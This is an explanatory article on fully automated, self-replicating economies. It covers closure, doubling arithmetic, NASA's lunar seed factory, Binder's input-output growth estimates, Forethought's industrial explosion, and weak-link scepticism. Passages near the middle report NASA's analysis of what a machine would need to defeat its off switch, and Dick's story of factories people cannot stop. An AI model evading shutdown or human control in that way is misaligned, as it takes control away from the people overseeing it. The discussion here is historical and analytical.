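# Robots that build robots: what a fully automated economy would mean for the environment and for human control

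## What it means for machines to build machines

In a fully automated economy, machines do all the work of production, from mining ore to designing the next generation of machines, without human workers, managers or inventors. No country has one. The idea dates from the late 1940s, when the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. A NASA study later sketched a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon, and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics has since led researchers to ask whether something similar could happen on Earth. They disagree about how fast such an economy could grow, how that growth would affect the climate, land and mineral deposits, and whether people would still direct it.

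### Why a whole network has to replicate

A robot that assembles another robot does only the last step of the work. An industrial robot contains motors, gearboxes, bearings, cables, sensors and chips. The motors need copper wire, steel and magnets. The copper has to be mined, crushed, smelted and refined, and the smelter needs heat-resistant brick and a power supply. Each of these needs other machines and materials in turn. The machines can replicate only when together they can produce everything in these supply chains. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, therefore predicts that machines across many factories will replicate collectively, and that no single robot will be able to copy itself. A set of mines, factories, power plants and robots that can together make all of their own parts is a self-replicating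 production system.

Replication is less impressive when more of the parts come ready-made. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of NASA's 1980 summer study, describes a hypothetical row of industrial robots in which one works and the others lack only a fuse. The working robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, which then works too. In a sense the robot has reproduced, but someone else did nearly all of the manufacturing, which a factory starting from raw soil would have to do itself.

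### Closure

A production system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and know-how that it can supply itself. A system with high closure by weight can still depend completely on outside suppliers to reproduce. For example, a 100-ton factory that makes 95% of its own parts by weight must buy the other 5 tons, mostly computer chips, and cannot build a second factory until it receives another 5 tons. Ten doublings would add 1,023 factories and require more than 5,000 tons of purchased parts, so the factories can multiply only as fast as chipmakers expand production.

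The NASA team split closure into matter, energy and information. A factory that makes all its own parts but relies on instructions from engineers elsewhere has matter closure without information closure. Closure also depends on quantity and speed, because a system that can make every kind of part may still make too few of them or make them too slowly.

If the factory lacks bearings, its designers can add a machine that grinds them, but that machine has parts the factory may not yet make. The team's condition for success was that each part on the list require, on average, fewer than one new part. If that average is *k*, the complete list is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, or 1/(1 − *k*), times as long as the original. At *k* = 0.5 the list doubles, at 0.9 it grows tenfold, and at 1 it never ends. World industry already meets this condition, since all its machines are made with other machines, but it spans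 the planet and relies on people throughout. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space, cited by the team, put closure at 90 to 96%, but for plants that made products and did not replicate. Engineers called the remainder "vitamin parts", meaning light, hard-to-make items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The team's own calculation dealt with chemical elements. To reach full closure, a factory built from only 18 elements would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of itself. With the 84-element mix that American industry uses, the figure was 2,984 kilograms. Yet every design the team tested passed 90% at 2 to 14 kilograms. Because the last tenth requires ten to a thousand times as much digging, the team thought it might well be cheaper to import the final 5 to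 10% from Earth. These percentages probably overstate how self-sufficient the factory would be, since it would still have to turn the right elements into complex parts such as processors.

### Doubling

A system that can build every part of itself can use its output to expand, and its growth then compounds. Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024, twenty by about a million and thirty by about a billion. The doubling time is roughly 0.69 divided by the yearly growth rate, so an economy that grows by 7% a year doubles in about ten years and takes about a century to grow a thousandfold. With a doubling time of one year, the same increase would take a decade.

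The NASA team applied this arithmetic to a 100-ton "seed" factory that makes 100 tons of its own components each working year. After a year of setting up there is one unit, and ten doublings later there are 1,024, together producing 102,400 tons a year. The team also tabulated a faster schedule, in which all existing units work together on the next one, so *N* units finish it in 1/*N* of a working year. The number of units then multiplies by about 2.7 each working year, compared with 2 under simple doubling.

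The study's most striking claim is that after 18 years the factory could produce more than 4 billion tons a year, roughly the industrial output of all humanity at the time. This claim is based on the faster schedule, for which the table shows about 3.7 billion tons. Simple doubling over the same period gives 13 million tons, about 280 times less. The 18 years are working years, equal to 36 calendar years in the table.

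No system can keep doubling forever in a finite space. Even a factory spreading over flat ground soon has trouble doubling, because units in the middle have no free edge to build on unless transport lines carry materials in and new machines out.

### Labour, direction and demand

People now supply the economy with labour, direction and final demand. Their labour includes driving trucks and fitting parts. Direction covers deciding what to make, managing the work and inventing new products and methods. People also supply final demand, since production ends in goods and services that somebody wants to use.

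These roles can disappear in different orders. Forethought expects AI systems to take over direction first, watching manual workers through phone cameras and microphones and telling them what to do. Capable robots would replace the workers later. The NASA team described the opposite arrangement, in which robots do all the physical work on the Moon while operators on Earth control them remotely. Material replication would still go ahead. The team added that people might live inside the factory and help it reproduce, since "manned machine economies can also self-replicate".

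People might still provide final demand after they stop working and managing, because they could own the machines and choose what to consume. But growth does not strictly require consumers. Mines can supply smelters, smelters can supply robot factories and robot factories can supply mines, with little or nothing left over for households. Human agency, meaning people's ability to decide what the economy makes, to change its course and to stop it, therefore depends more on who directs the economy than on who does the work. A given amount of mining and smelting may have the same effect on the climate and the land whoever directs it.

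### Better designs as well as more machines

A production system can expand without improving. In a paper on the same lunar factory, Freitas and Zachary (1981) distinguished three processes. Replication copies the system, growth makes it larger on the same design, and evolution changes its parts so that it becomes more complex in structure or function. "Self-improving" refers to evolution. The chain designs better machines, then builds the next generation to the better design.

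Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two feedback loops for computer chips. In the technology loop, AI systems design better chips, which run more capable AI systems, which design even better chips. In the production loop, robots mine and transport raw materials, and build and operate more chip factories. The production loop is slower because a new chip factory takes years to build, whereas fitting a new design into existing factories takes months.

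If robots build more robots to a fixed design and have enough resources, the time it takes their number to double stays the same. If a better design makes robots twice as easy to build, the doubling time halves. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every third doubling. Ten doublings then take a little under five and a half years instead of ten. Forethought calls this kind of rapid, accelerating growth in physical production an industrial explosion. Its estimate that robots might at first double in about a year depends on many assumptions about costs and construction times.

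### From von Neumann to the lunar factory

Von Neumann came to the subject through his interest in very complex machines and their likeness to living things. He saw the main difficulty as one of logic. A machine that copies itself seems to need a complete description of itself, but since the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. He avoided this regress by having the machine follow its instructions to build a new machine, then copy the instructions without interpreting them and put the copy in the new machine. Living cells use DNA in much the same way.

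Von Neumann's informal model of a self-replicating machine sat in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against a memory tape, and either fastens it in place or throws it back if it is the wrong one. His rigorous version used a mathematical grid in which every square is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. On this grid he designed a pattern that could construct other patterns, including itself. The work removed the logical objection to self-replicating machines, but it did not address the industrial problem of making the parts, which the models assume are already supplied. It also barely addressed whether a line of machines could improve from one generation to the next. The models contain no natural surroundings or people, so questions of environmental harm and human control do not arise.

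According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), only a few specialists knew of these ideas until John Kemeny described them in *Scientific American* in 1955. A year later, the mathematician Edward F. Moore made the first known proposal for putting such machines to practical use in *Artificial Living Plants* (1956). His machine would stand on the seashore and run on sunlight. It would take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium and chlorine from the sea, and silicon from the beach. It would then refine these materials, make wires, gears and pipes, and assemble a copy of itself. Owners would harvest the machines for their materials, as farmers harvest cotton. Later models might float on the ocean or occupy deserts and Antarctica.

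Moore considered the logic solved and the mechanical engineering a matter of time and money. He thought chemistry was the hard part because the machine had to make conductors, insulators, magnetic materials and furnace linings from what lay around it. He therefore wanted the shortest possible list of materials, even if that meant using inefficient processes. He proposed to judge every design choice by the doubling time. He thought six months or a year would be a great success, but a machine that doubled no faster than money at compound interest would be a poor investment. Size affects the doubling time because a machine twice as long, wide and thick needs eight times the energy to make its materials but catches only four times the sunlight, so it takes about twice as long to copy itself.

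Moore foresaw many of the problems such machines could cause. He calculated that a single machine, doubling once a year, would become more than a billion in 30 years, and that the machines would soon fill the oceans and continents if nobody limited them. He expected ecologists to object to the competition with natural plants for sunlight, and governments to need international controls and to have to allocate areas for production. He preferred exact copies to machines that could mutate, in case later generations acquired undesirable traits. He also considered demand, noting that machines that extracted gold from seawater would soon make gold almost worthless, whereas fresh water would stay useful. He did not propose a device for stopping the machines or explain what would happen if states refused to agree on limits.

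Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac" had already described a failure of that sort in 1955. In the story, an automatic network of factories survives a devastating war and keeps delivering goods to the people who are left, while consuming the raw materials they need to restart their own industries. They cannot persuade it to hand production back. Eventually they trick neighbouring factories into fighting over tungsten, but they then discover that a damaged factory is firing out metal seeds, which have begun to grow into small factories. Stopping the system proves harder than building it. The machines do the work and control production, and people still receive the products, but refusing them has no effect.

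The NASA team of 1980 was the first of these to estimate the weights of the components. Its seed included 12 tons of robots to pave the site with melted rock, 4.4 tons of mining robots and a 22-ton canopy of solar cells, along with plants for chemical processing, fabrication and assembly. The team estimated a total mass of 63 to 146 tons and a power requirement of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. It chose 100 tons partly because about four Apollo missions could have landed that much. It also chose one working year as a trial value for the replication time, then checked this for consistency against rough estimates of mass and power. The one-year figure is therefore an assumption, not evidence that factories can copy themselves in a year. The team considered closure the hard part and expected to reach it only by repeatedly revising the design.

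The study presented the Moon as a way to spare the Earth, where heavy industry might give way to "controlled wilderness". The team conceded that critics might see replicating machines on Earth as automated strip-miners, but replied that such a rich society would insist on an intact environment, that the machines could restore the land after mining it, and that they could use rubbish dumps as ore. All three replies assume that people would still give the orders and would choose restoration over more output. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the team was less confident, fearing that abundance would encourage careless behaviour and that gas leaking from millions of lunar factories might give the Moon a troublesome atmosphere.

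The team acknowledged that it could not settle many questions about control. Designers could write a limit on the number of copies into the machines' instructions, or cut a factory's main power line by radio, which should be fairly easy where one plant supplies all the electricity. Machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons would be harder to contain once they were numerous, and the team even considered predator machines that would dismantle them. The team also worried about selection, because a machine that neglected its assigned work to copy itself would leave more descendants than one that did its job.

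The team then concluded that, to defeat its own off switch, a machine would at least need to be able to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and rebuild its own hardware. They thought a machine lacking even one of these abilities probably could not escape, but they left open whether all four would be enough. They also noted that people's dependence on large systems can make those systems hard to shut down, however simple the machines are. They asked whether anyone could now "unplug" the Social Security Administration, the agency that pays American pensions, and wrote that undoing the industrial revolution would kill hundreds of millions of people.

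## The case that a fully automated economy could double in about a year

Physical output in rich countries now takes decades to double. A few researchers argue that full automation could shorten this to about a year, even with today's production methods and no further inventions. They argue that growth is limited by labour, the one input that industry cannot manufacture. Factories can make more lathes, trucks and cement, but a country that doubled its factories would have nobody to staff half of them, so each new machine adds less output than the one before. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) argues that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital. If robots could do every job, industry could manufacture its workforce too. Mines, power plants, factories and robots could then expand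 together, and growth would compound.

Binder, a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has worked out the most detailed version of this case. It depends on AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). He does not think current systems are close to AGI, but he expects capable robots to follow soon after it, because an AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Operators have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, and surgeons and underwater builders use them too. Binder concludes that machines can do skilled physical work under competent control, and that robots have mainly lacked that control. AI would not have to replace every worker, because this kind of growth requires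 automating mining, manufacturing, construction and energy supply, but not services such as childcare.

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, and some, such as Jones and Tonetti, expect the tasks that machines do badly to hold back all the others. Binder replies that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen. He accepts that this prediction may be right, but considers it a claim about technology, not economics.

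### How quickly capital can rebuild itself

An economy with only one industry shows what sets the speed. Its product can serve as a material or as a machine, and robots do all the work. Suppose it makes *Y* units a year and uses up a share *a* of them as inputs, such as fuel and metal. Each unit of yearly output requires *k* units of capital, which includes buildings, machines, robots and computers, and a fraction *d* of this capital wears out every year. If nobody consumes anything, (1 − *a*)*Y* − *dkY* is left over as new capital. Dividing this by the existing capital, *kY*, gives the growth rate:

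*g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *d*

With the illustrative values *a* = 0.5, *k* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.08, *g* is about 0.75 a year and output doubles in about 11 months. If each unit of output needs twice as much capital, so that *k* = 1.2, *g* falls to about 0.34 and doubling takes about two years. Doubling the rate of wear instead adds little more than a month to the original doubling time. The speed therefore depends mostly on how much capital each unit of output needs. The formula does not include the number of workers or the amount of research.

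### Binder's calculation for about 400 industries

Real industries make different goods and need different ones. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of articles, Binder replaces the three numbers with three tables, or matrices. Matrix *A* gives the dollars of each good that an industry uses up per dollar of its own output, for example the electricity that goes into a dollar of aluminium. Matrix *B* gives the dollars of each good that the industry must hold as buildings and equipment, and matrix *D* gives the amount of these that it must replace each year. If *x* lists the output of every industry, and all industries grow at the same rate *g* with no consumption, then

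*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Everything the economy makes is used up as an input, replaces old capital or adds to it. Only one value of *g* allows every industry to have a positive output. This value, an eigenvalue of the system, is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The matching *x* gives the relative sizes the industries must have.

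An economy's growth rate depends on the relative sizes of its industries, as an invented economy with two industries shows. Making $1 of steel a year requires $2 of installed machines. Making $1 of machines a year requires $1 of installed machines and uses up 50 cents of steel. Nothing wears out. If the economy makes $50 of steel and $100 of machines a year, it has $200 of machines installed, the machine factories use all the steel, and its capital grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. If it makes $100 of steel and the same $100 of machines, it has $300 of machines installed and half the steel is surplus, so its capital grows at a rate of only about 0.33 a year.

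Binder solves this problem for 398 industries using the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry, and official figures for equipment, buildings and wear. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, construction rises from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robot manufacturing takes up 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

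Growth also depends on how many hours machines run, because a lathe that stands idle at night still counts as capital. Binder calculates growth at four levels of utilisation. At the "emergency" level, plants run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The highest level allows no stops. The table gives annual growth rates from his May 2026 revision, which used more realistic costs for robots and computing and produced moderately lower results. Each row adds a cost to those above it.

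| | Current use | Full capacity in existing shifts | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With everything except consumption included, the economy grows by 0.59 a year at emergency utilisation and doubles in 1.2 years. Running round the clock, it grows by 0.95 a year and doubles in about nine months. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two, because robots could repair machines faster than human crews but could not avoid every stoppage. The mining row doubles the capital that mines and wells need, as a proxy for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels.

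### Robots, building times and consumption

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. Humanoid robots now cost up to a few hundred thousand dollars, but manufacturers make them in small numbers, and he compares their parts to those of a car. A robot that works almost continuously replaces about four full-time workers. At $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks.

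Computing is harder to price. Binder starts from a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could plausibly match a human brain. On that basis, one server with eight AI chips would replace about 130 workers and cost $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Binder says the server would pay for itself in about a week, although his figures for wages and server costs imply two to three weeks.

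The difference hardly affects the result, but a much larger error would. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needed ten times as much computing, growth at emergency utilisation would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. In his shorter article, Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not have a significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of two-fifths. The computing requirement could also be more than ten times higher, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. In forum comments, Binder, writing as djbinder, concedes that costs a thousand times higher could greatly slow growth, but he expects them to fall before long.

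Construction lags reduce growth because capital earns nothing while it waits. Interest rates today make a two-year wait fairly cheap. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the same wait costs more than two doublings. For a single industry, if *r* is the growth rate with no lag and τ is the time between making a capital good and using it, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *r*e^(−*g*τ)

When *r* is 0.79, a lag of half a year lowers growth to 0.59, and a lag of two years lowers it to 0.37. Binder's full model gives almost the same growth rate, 0.58, when all capital has a half-year lag. Long lags also reduce the benefit of better machinery. Doubling *r* doubles growth when there is no lag, but raises it by only about 45% when the lag is two years.

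The main table uses an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The average lag for a structure is about half its building time, because the last materials arrive shortly before it opens, so six months corresponds to a year of construction. That is faster than many factories are built today, since most take one to two years, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could plausibly finish industrial buildings in three to six months.

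Consumption could slow growth at least as much. In the standard economic model, a planner who weighs present against future consumption chooses a growth rate of (*g* − ρ)/η. Here *g* is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. With ρ close to zero, growth halves if η is 2, while if η is 1 the planner saves everything, which no real population would do. Binder's illustrative case gives doubling times of about 2.2 years at emergency utilisation and 1.2 years with round-the-clock running. His later article gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, with the goods and services people receive doubling at the same rate.

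Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two countries start at the same size and could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years. He acknowledges that danger could lower reinvestment, because people who fear a catastrophe have less reason to save.

### What comes from measurement

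Official statistics provide the figures for purchases between industries, the value of their equipment and buildings, and how quickly these wear out. Economists have long used such tables successfully. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who developed the method, projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But his projection covered five years of an economy with human workers, while Binder applies the method to one that would transform itself within a decade.

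The result is most sensitive to the inputs with the weakest data. Official capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives each of his 398 industries the capital requirements of its broad group. He also acknowledges that he could miss a shortage of advanced chips within a larger industry. Robot manufacturing has no accounts of its own, so he models it as a combination of machinery, electronics, motor vehicles and electrical equipment, and uses a car factory to represent its buildings and machines.

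The running hours are partly measured and partly extrapolated. Manufacturers tell the US Census Bureau what they could produce in an emergency, but nobody has run a whole economy at that level for years at a time. At the highest level, builders also work all 168 hours of the week, compared with an average of 40 now. Binder assumes that machines wear out at the same yearly rate however hard they run. If wear increased in proportion to output, the growth rate would be about 0.025 a year lower at emergency utilisation and 0.09 lower with continuous running, which would not change the conclusion.

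Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considers distorted, the growth rates with free labour at current utilisation range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France. The rate for the United States is 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on anything peculiar to American industry. It does not test whether machines can replace the workers, because every country's figure assumes that they can.

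The result depends mostly on that assumption. Binder supposes that someone has already developed the necessary AI and robots, that they are affordable, and that each industry needs the same materials and capital per unit of output however large it becomes, apart from the allowance for mining and energy. The input-output tables can then show how fast such an economy could grow, but not whether or when anyone will build it. Vasco Grilo made a similar point when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Grilo thought the analyses showed that an industrial explosion is possible but provided very little information about how likely it is.

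### The transition from today's economy

An economy can grow at its von Neumann rate only once its industries have the right relative sizes. The American economy produces too many services and consumer goods for this, and too few machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how long it would take to adjust these proportions if full automation arrived now.

He begins with a simple case in which investors put a share *s* of national output each year into a separate, fully automated sector, which grows at rate *g* and reinvests everything it makes. If the sector needs *k* units of capital per unit of output, it becomes as large as the rest of the economy after ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)/*g* years. The share affects the result only through a logarithm, so it matters much less than the growth rate. Investing 13% of output, roughly what the United States now spends on structures,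 equipment and housing, doubles total output in about five years. Investing only 0.1% doubles it in about twelve.

The fuller model divides the economy into 71 industries and has a hypothetical planner expand it while people consume as much as they do today. Whether the planner ultimately wants more electricity or more shoes, the fastest approach over a long enough period is to build up the industries that make capital goods, then switch to the desired product near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey can save time by detouring to a fast road.

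Machinery and metals double within months because current output is so small compared with what the planner needs. Power supply takes the longest of the industries that growth depends on, because it is already large and new power plants need a lot of capital. Binder uses utility output to measure the whole economy for this reason and because everything else needs energy. At emergency utilisation, utility output doubles after 2.4 years, quadruples after 3.8 years and reaches eight times its original level after 4.9 years. If plants keep their current hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years.

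These figures leave out construction lags. With an average lag of half a year and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even at emergency utilisation, and the second takes another 2.3. With a lag of one year and 30% reinvested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, and the economy has not doubled again after ten years. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output brings no further gain, because the machine-making industries cannot expand faster. Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for reuse saves a few months at most, since people still need most of them and the surplus is largely housing.

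The number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares this with research by Epoch AI, which considered it plausible that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

The transition depends on assumptions about saving and planning as well as on the production data. In the version where consumption stays fixed, the share of output invested passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, compared with about 18% for private investment in the United States today. Binder writes that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such a world, and tests a range of values instead. The planner also starts with mature automation and makes no mistakes. Real firms would need time to learn how to build robot factories, although an economy that had already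 moved towards automation before AGI arrived would have less to change.

### Older methods and cheaper machines

The first two parts of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assume that robots take over today's production methods unchanged. But firms chose these methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap, and in a robot economy labour would be cheap and borrowing expensive. In the third part, Binder estimates how much faster the economy could grow with methods better suited to those conditions. His central estimate is a continuous growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means the economy would double every four to eight months.

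The change he trusts most is removing whatever exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments, driver's cabs and staff lunches. This raises growth to 0.88 a year at emergency utilisation, assuming that AI eliminates all time spent on regulation and that builders match the fastest construction times demonstrated so far.

Three further changes are less certain. First, management could improve. Plants at the 90th percentile of an industry produce about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of this gap. Second, he expects firms to buy cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life. Third, since robots would do a worker's job for about 8% of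 the wage, industries could use more labour and less machinery. All the changes together give 1.28 to 1.41 a year.

The higher figure depends on how far engineers could lighten each kind of building and machine. Binder says these limits are engineering estimates by the AI model Claude, with no empirical figures to support them. Estimates of how readily firms swap machines for labour come from small changes in wages, but he applies them to a fall of more than 90%.

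Historical records offer firmer support. The United States has published input-output tables since 1947, and the von Neumann growth rate that Binder calculates from them has more than halved since then. Industry raised output per worker mainly by giving each worker more machinery, so it now needs more capital per unit of output. In Binder's example, a 1947 steel mill has fifty workers, compared with five in a 2017 mill, but uses less capital per ton. The older mill would therefore be the better investment if cheap robots could replace the workers.

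He tests this with a computer program that chooses the cheapest method for each product from the tables of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. An old method comes with everything it used at the time, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also uses 1972 buildings and law firms. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across the decades. Growth reaches 1.12 a year when he uses only comparisons in physical units, such as tons or kilowatt-hours, for products that have changed little, and also removes the costs of human presence. It rises to between 1.69 and 1.84 when he adds the less certain comparisons, better management and cheaper equipment.

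The figure of 1.12 is better supported than the others because it is based on methods that factories actually used. But the records are incomplete, and Binder has to use the 1963 mix of buildings and equipment for 1947. He also hasn't redone his estimates of resource depletion for the new methods. Construction lags limit growth more as the growth rate rises, so at high rates much of the result depends on how quickly robots could build.

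### Forethought's three stages

Other writers reached high growth rates with simpler models. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) described computers that at first make workers more productive and later replace them, after which growth could become ten times faster or more. In 2023 the researcher Carl Shulman also argued that growth could far exceed what most economists expect. In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar go further than Binder by also trying to estimate how much growth would accelerate.

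Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and by doubling the number of manual workers as office jobs disappear. Their estimate is much more optimistic than Binder's allowance for better management. It assumes that average firms could match the best ones, although some of the differences between firms come from location, pricing and measurement error.

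In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how long it would take once robots build robots. The first starts from American manufacturers, which in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, they would need about two years to produce the equivalent of their own capital. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, because robot factories could run day and night and, in their judgement, AI might manage them two to four times as productively.

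The second estimate treats a robot as an investment. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, because the robots would have to build new factories instead of renting existing ones, and rushed construction is expensive. Cheap AI labour for design and management might halve the cost, which would bring the estimate down to about a year. They give this method less weight than the first.

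Davidson and Hadshar give a doubling time on the order of a year in the note's main text but suggest a few years at the end of its appendix. Their agreement with Binder is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they credit him and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his own work. Binder's calculation is the stronger of the two because it includes the mines, power plants and other suppliers that factories depend on.

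Growth would accelerate if robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the acceleration from experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to how much of it an industry has produced. Across the whole economy, cumulative production has to double about three times before costs halve. In energy and agriculture the figure ranges from 2 to 10 doublings, and for computer chips it is only 0.2. The only figure they found for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data. They conclude that robots will probably double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubles.

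If the growth rate doubles after every *n* doublings and the first doubling takes a year, the times add up to *n*(1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 2*n* years. With *n* = 3, the formula gives infinitely many robots after six years, so it must fail before then. Davidson and Hadshar extend their curves over a billionfold increase in humanoid robots, to 100 trillion, the number they think 5% of the Earth's sunlight could power. The doubling time falls to a few days if costs fall slowly and to a few hours in the middle case. In the fastest case it drops below a second, which is physically absurd, so the curves are a poor guide over such a range. The curves also come from industries in which engineers had years to learn from each doubling.

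In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines would build things almost atom by atom. As with Moore's seashore plants, smaller machines could copy themselves faster. Davidson and Hadshar look to living things for an upper limit on the speed. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days, while rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore put the fastest possible doubling time at days or weeks. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, whereas machines that started from ore and sunlight would have to make every material themselves.

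## The case that growth would stay slow

Most economists expect AI to raise growth slowly, including some who think the technology will keep improving fast. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones says AI is probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and could well speed up growth. But the American economy has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. People with a desktop computer now have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The computer can solve thousands of equations in an instant, but someone still has to decide which ones are worth solving.

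### Weak links

Jones calls tasks that hold back all the others "weak links". They matter when tasks are complements, meaning that doing more of one is of little use without doing more of the rest. For example, suppose a workshop has 100 workers, with five on each of the 20 tasks that every product needs, and finishes 100 products a day. If machines take over 19 of the tasks at almost no cost but the same five people do the last one, the workshop still finishes 100 products a day. Faster machines would only increase the number of unfinished products waiting for those five people.

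Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of economic growth in 2018. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments on both sides, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain that in the model, growth can accelerate sharply if AI automates research. An economy can also automate nearly everything and still grow slowly. The model helps to explain why the growth rate and the division of income between workers and owners have stayed fairly stable through decades of automation.

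Binder replies that automation frees workers to do the remaining tasks. In the workshop, the other 95 people can join the five, and output rises to 2,000 products a day. If people must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. That is a little over four doublings, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then.

His figure is also the lowest the theory gives once workers can move freely, because it assumes that every product needs all 20 tasks in fixed proportions. Usually firms can use more of what has become cheap and less of what is still expensive. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when proportions are fixed. If people keep a share *f* of the tasks and machines supply unlimited amounts of the others, the formula in Erdil and Besiroglu means that output grows by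 a factor of

(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks left to people | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times |

Estimates of σ for the United States range from 0.45 to 0.87, but they measure how easily firms substitute machines for workers in general, not one task for another. Erdil and Besiroglu also admit that nobody has good information about *f* and that unlimited machine input is an exaggeration. If AI added only nine times the work people now do on each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated.

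The sceptics' position is strongest in the top row. People might keep a quarter of all tasks because they do not trust AI systems to make important decisions unsupervised. With σ at 1/3, output would then rise eightfold and stop. If this took longer than about eight years, growth would average less than 30% a year, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. Binder's reply also depends on the freed workers being able to do the remaining work. A warehouse worker can learn to pack a different product in a day but cannot become a surgeon in a year. If nobody could change tasks and the tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, automating 19 out of 20 would add nothing to output.

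### Slow at first, then fast

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) gives the most detailed recent forecast based on weak links, though its figures are still preliminary. They find that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have. The gain from automating a task therefore comes mainly from giving it to something that improves faster. Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists.

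They then use the model to simulate the future. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) reports that output is only 4% higher by 2040 in the simulations, and that an explosion in growth may be detectable after 2100. To show how weak links limit the gains, Jones points out that software makes up about 2% of GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

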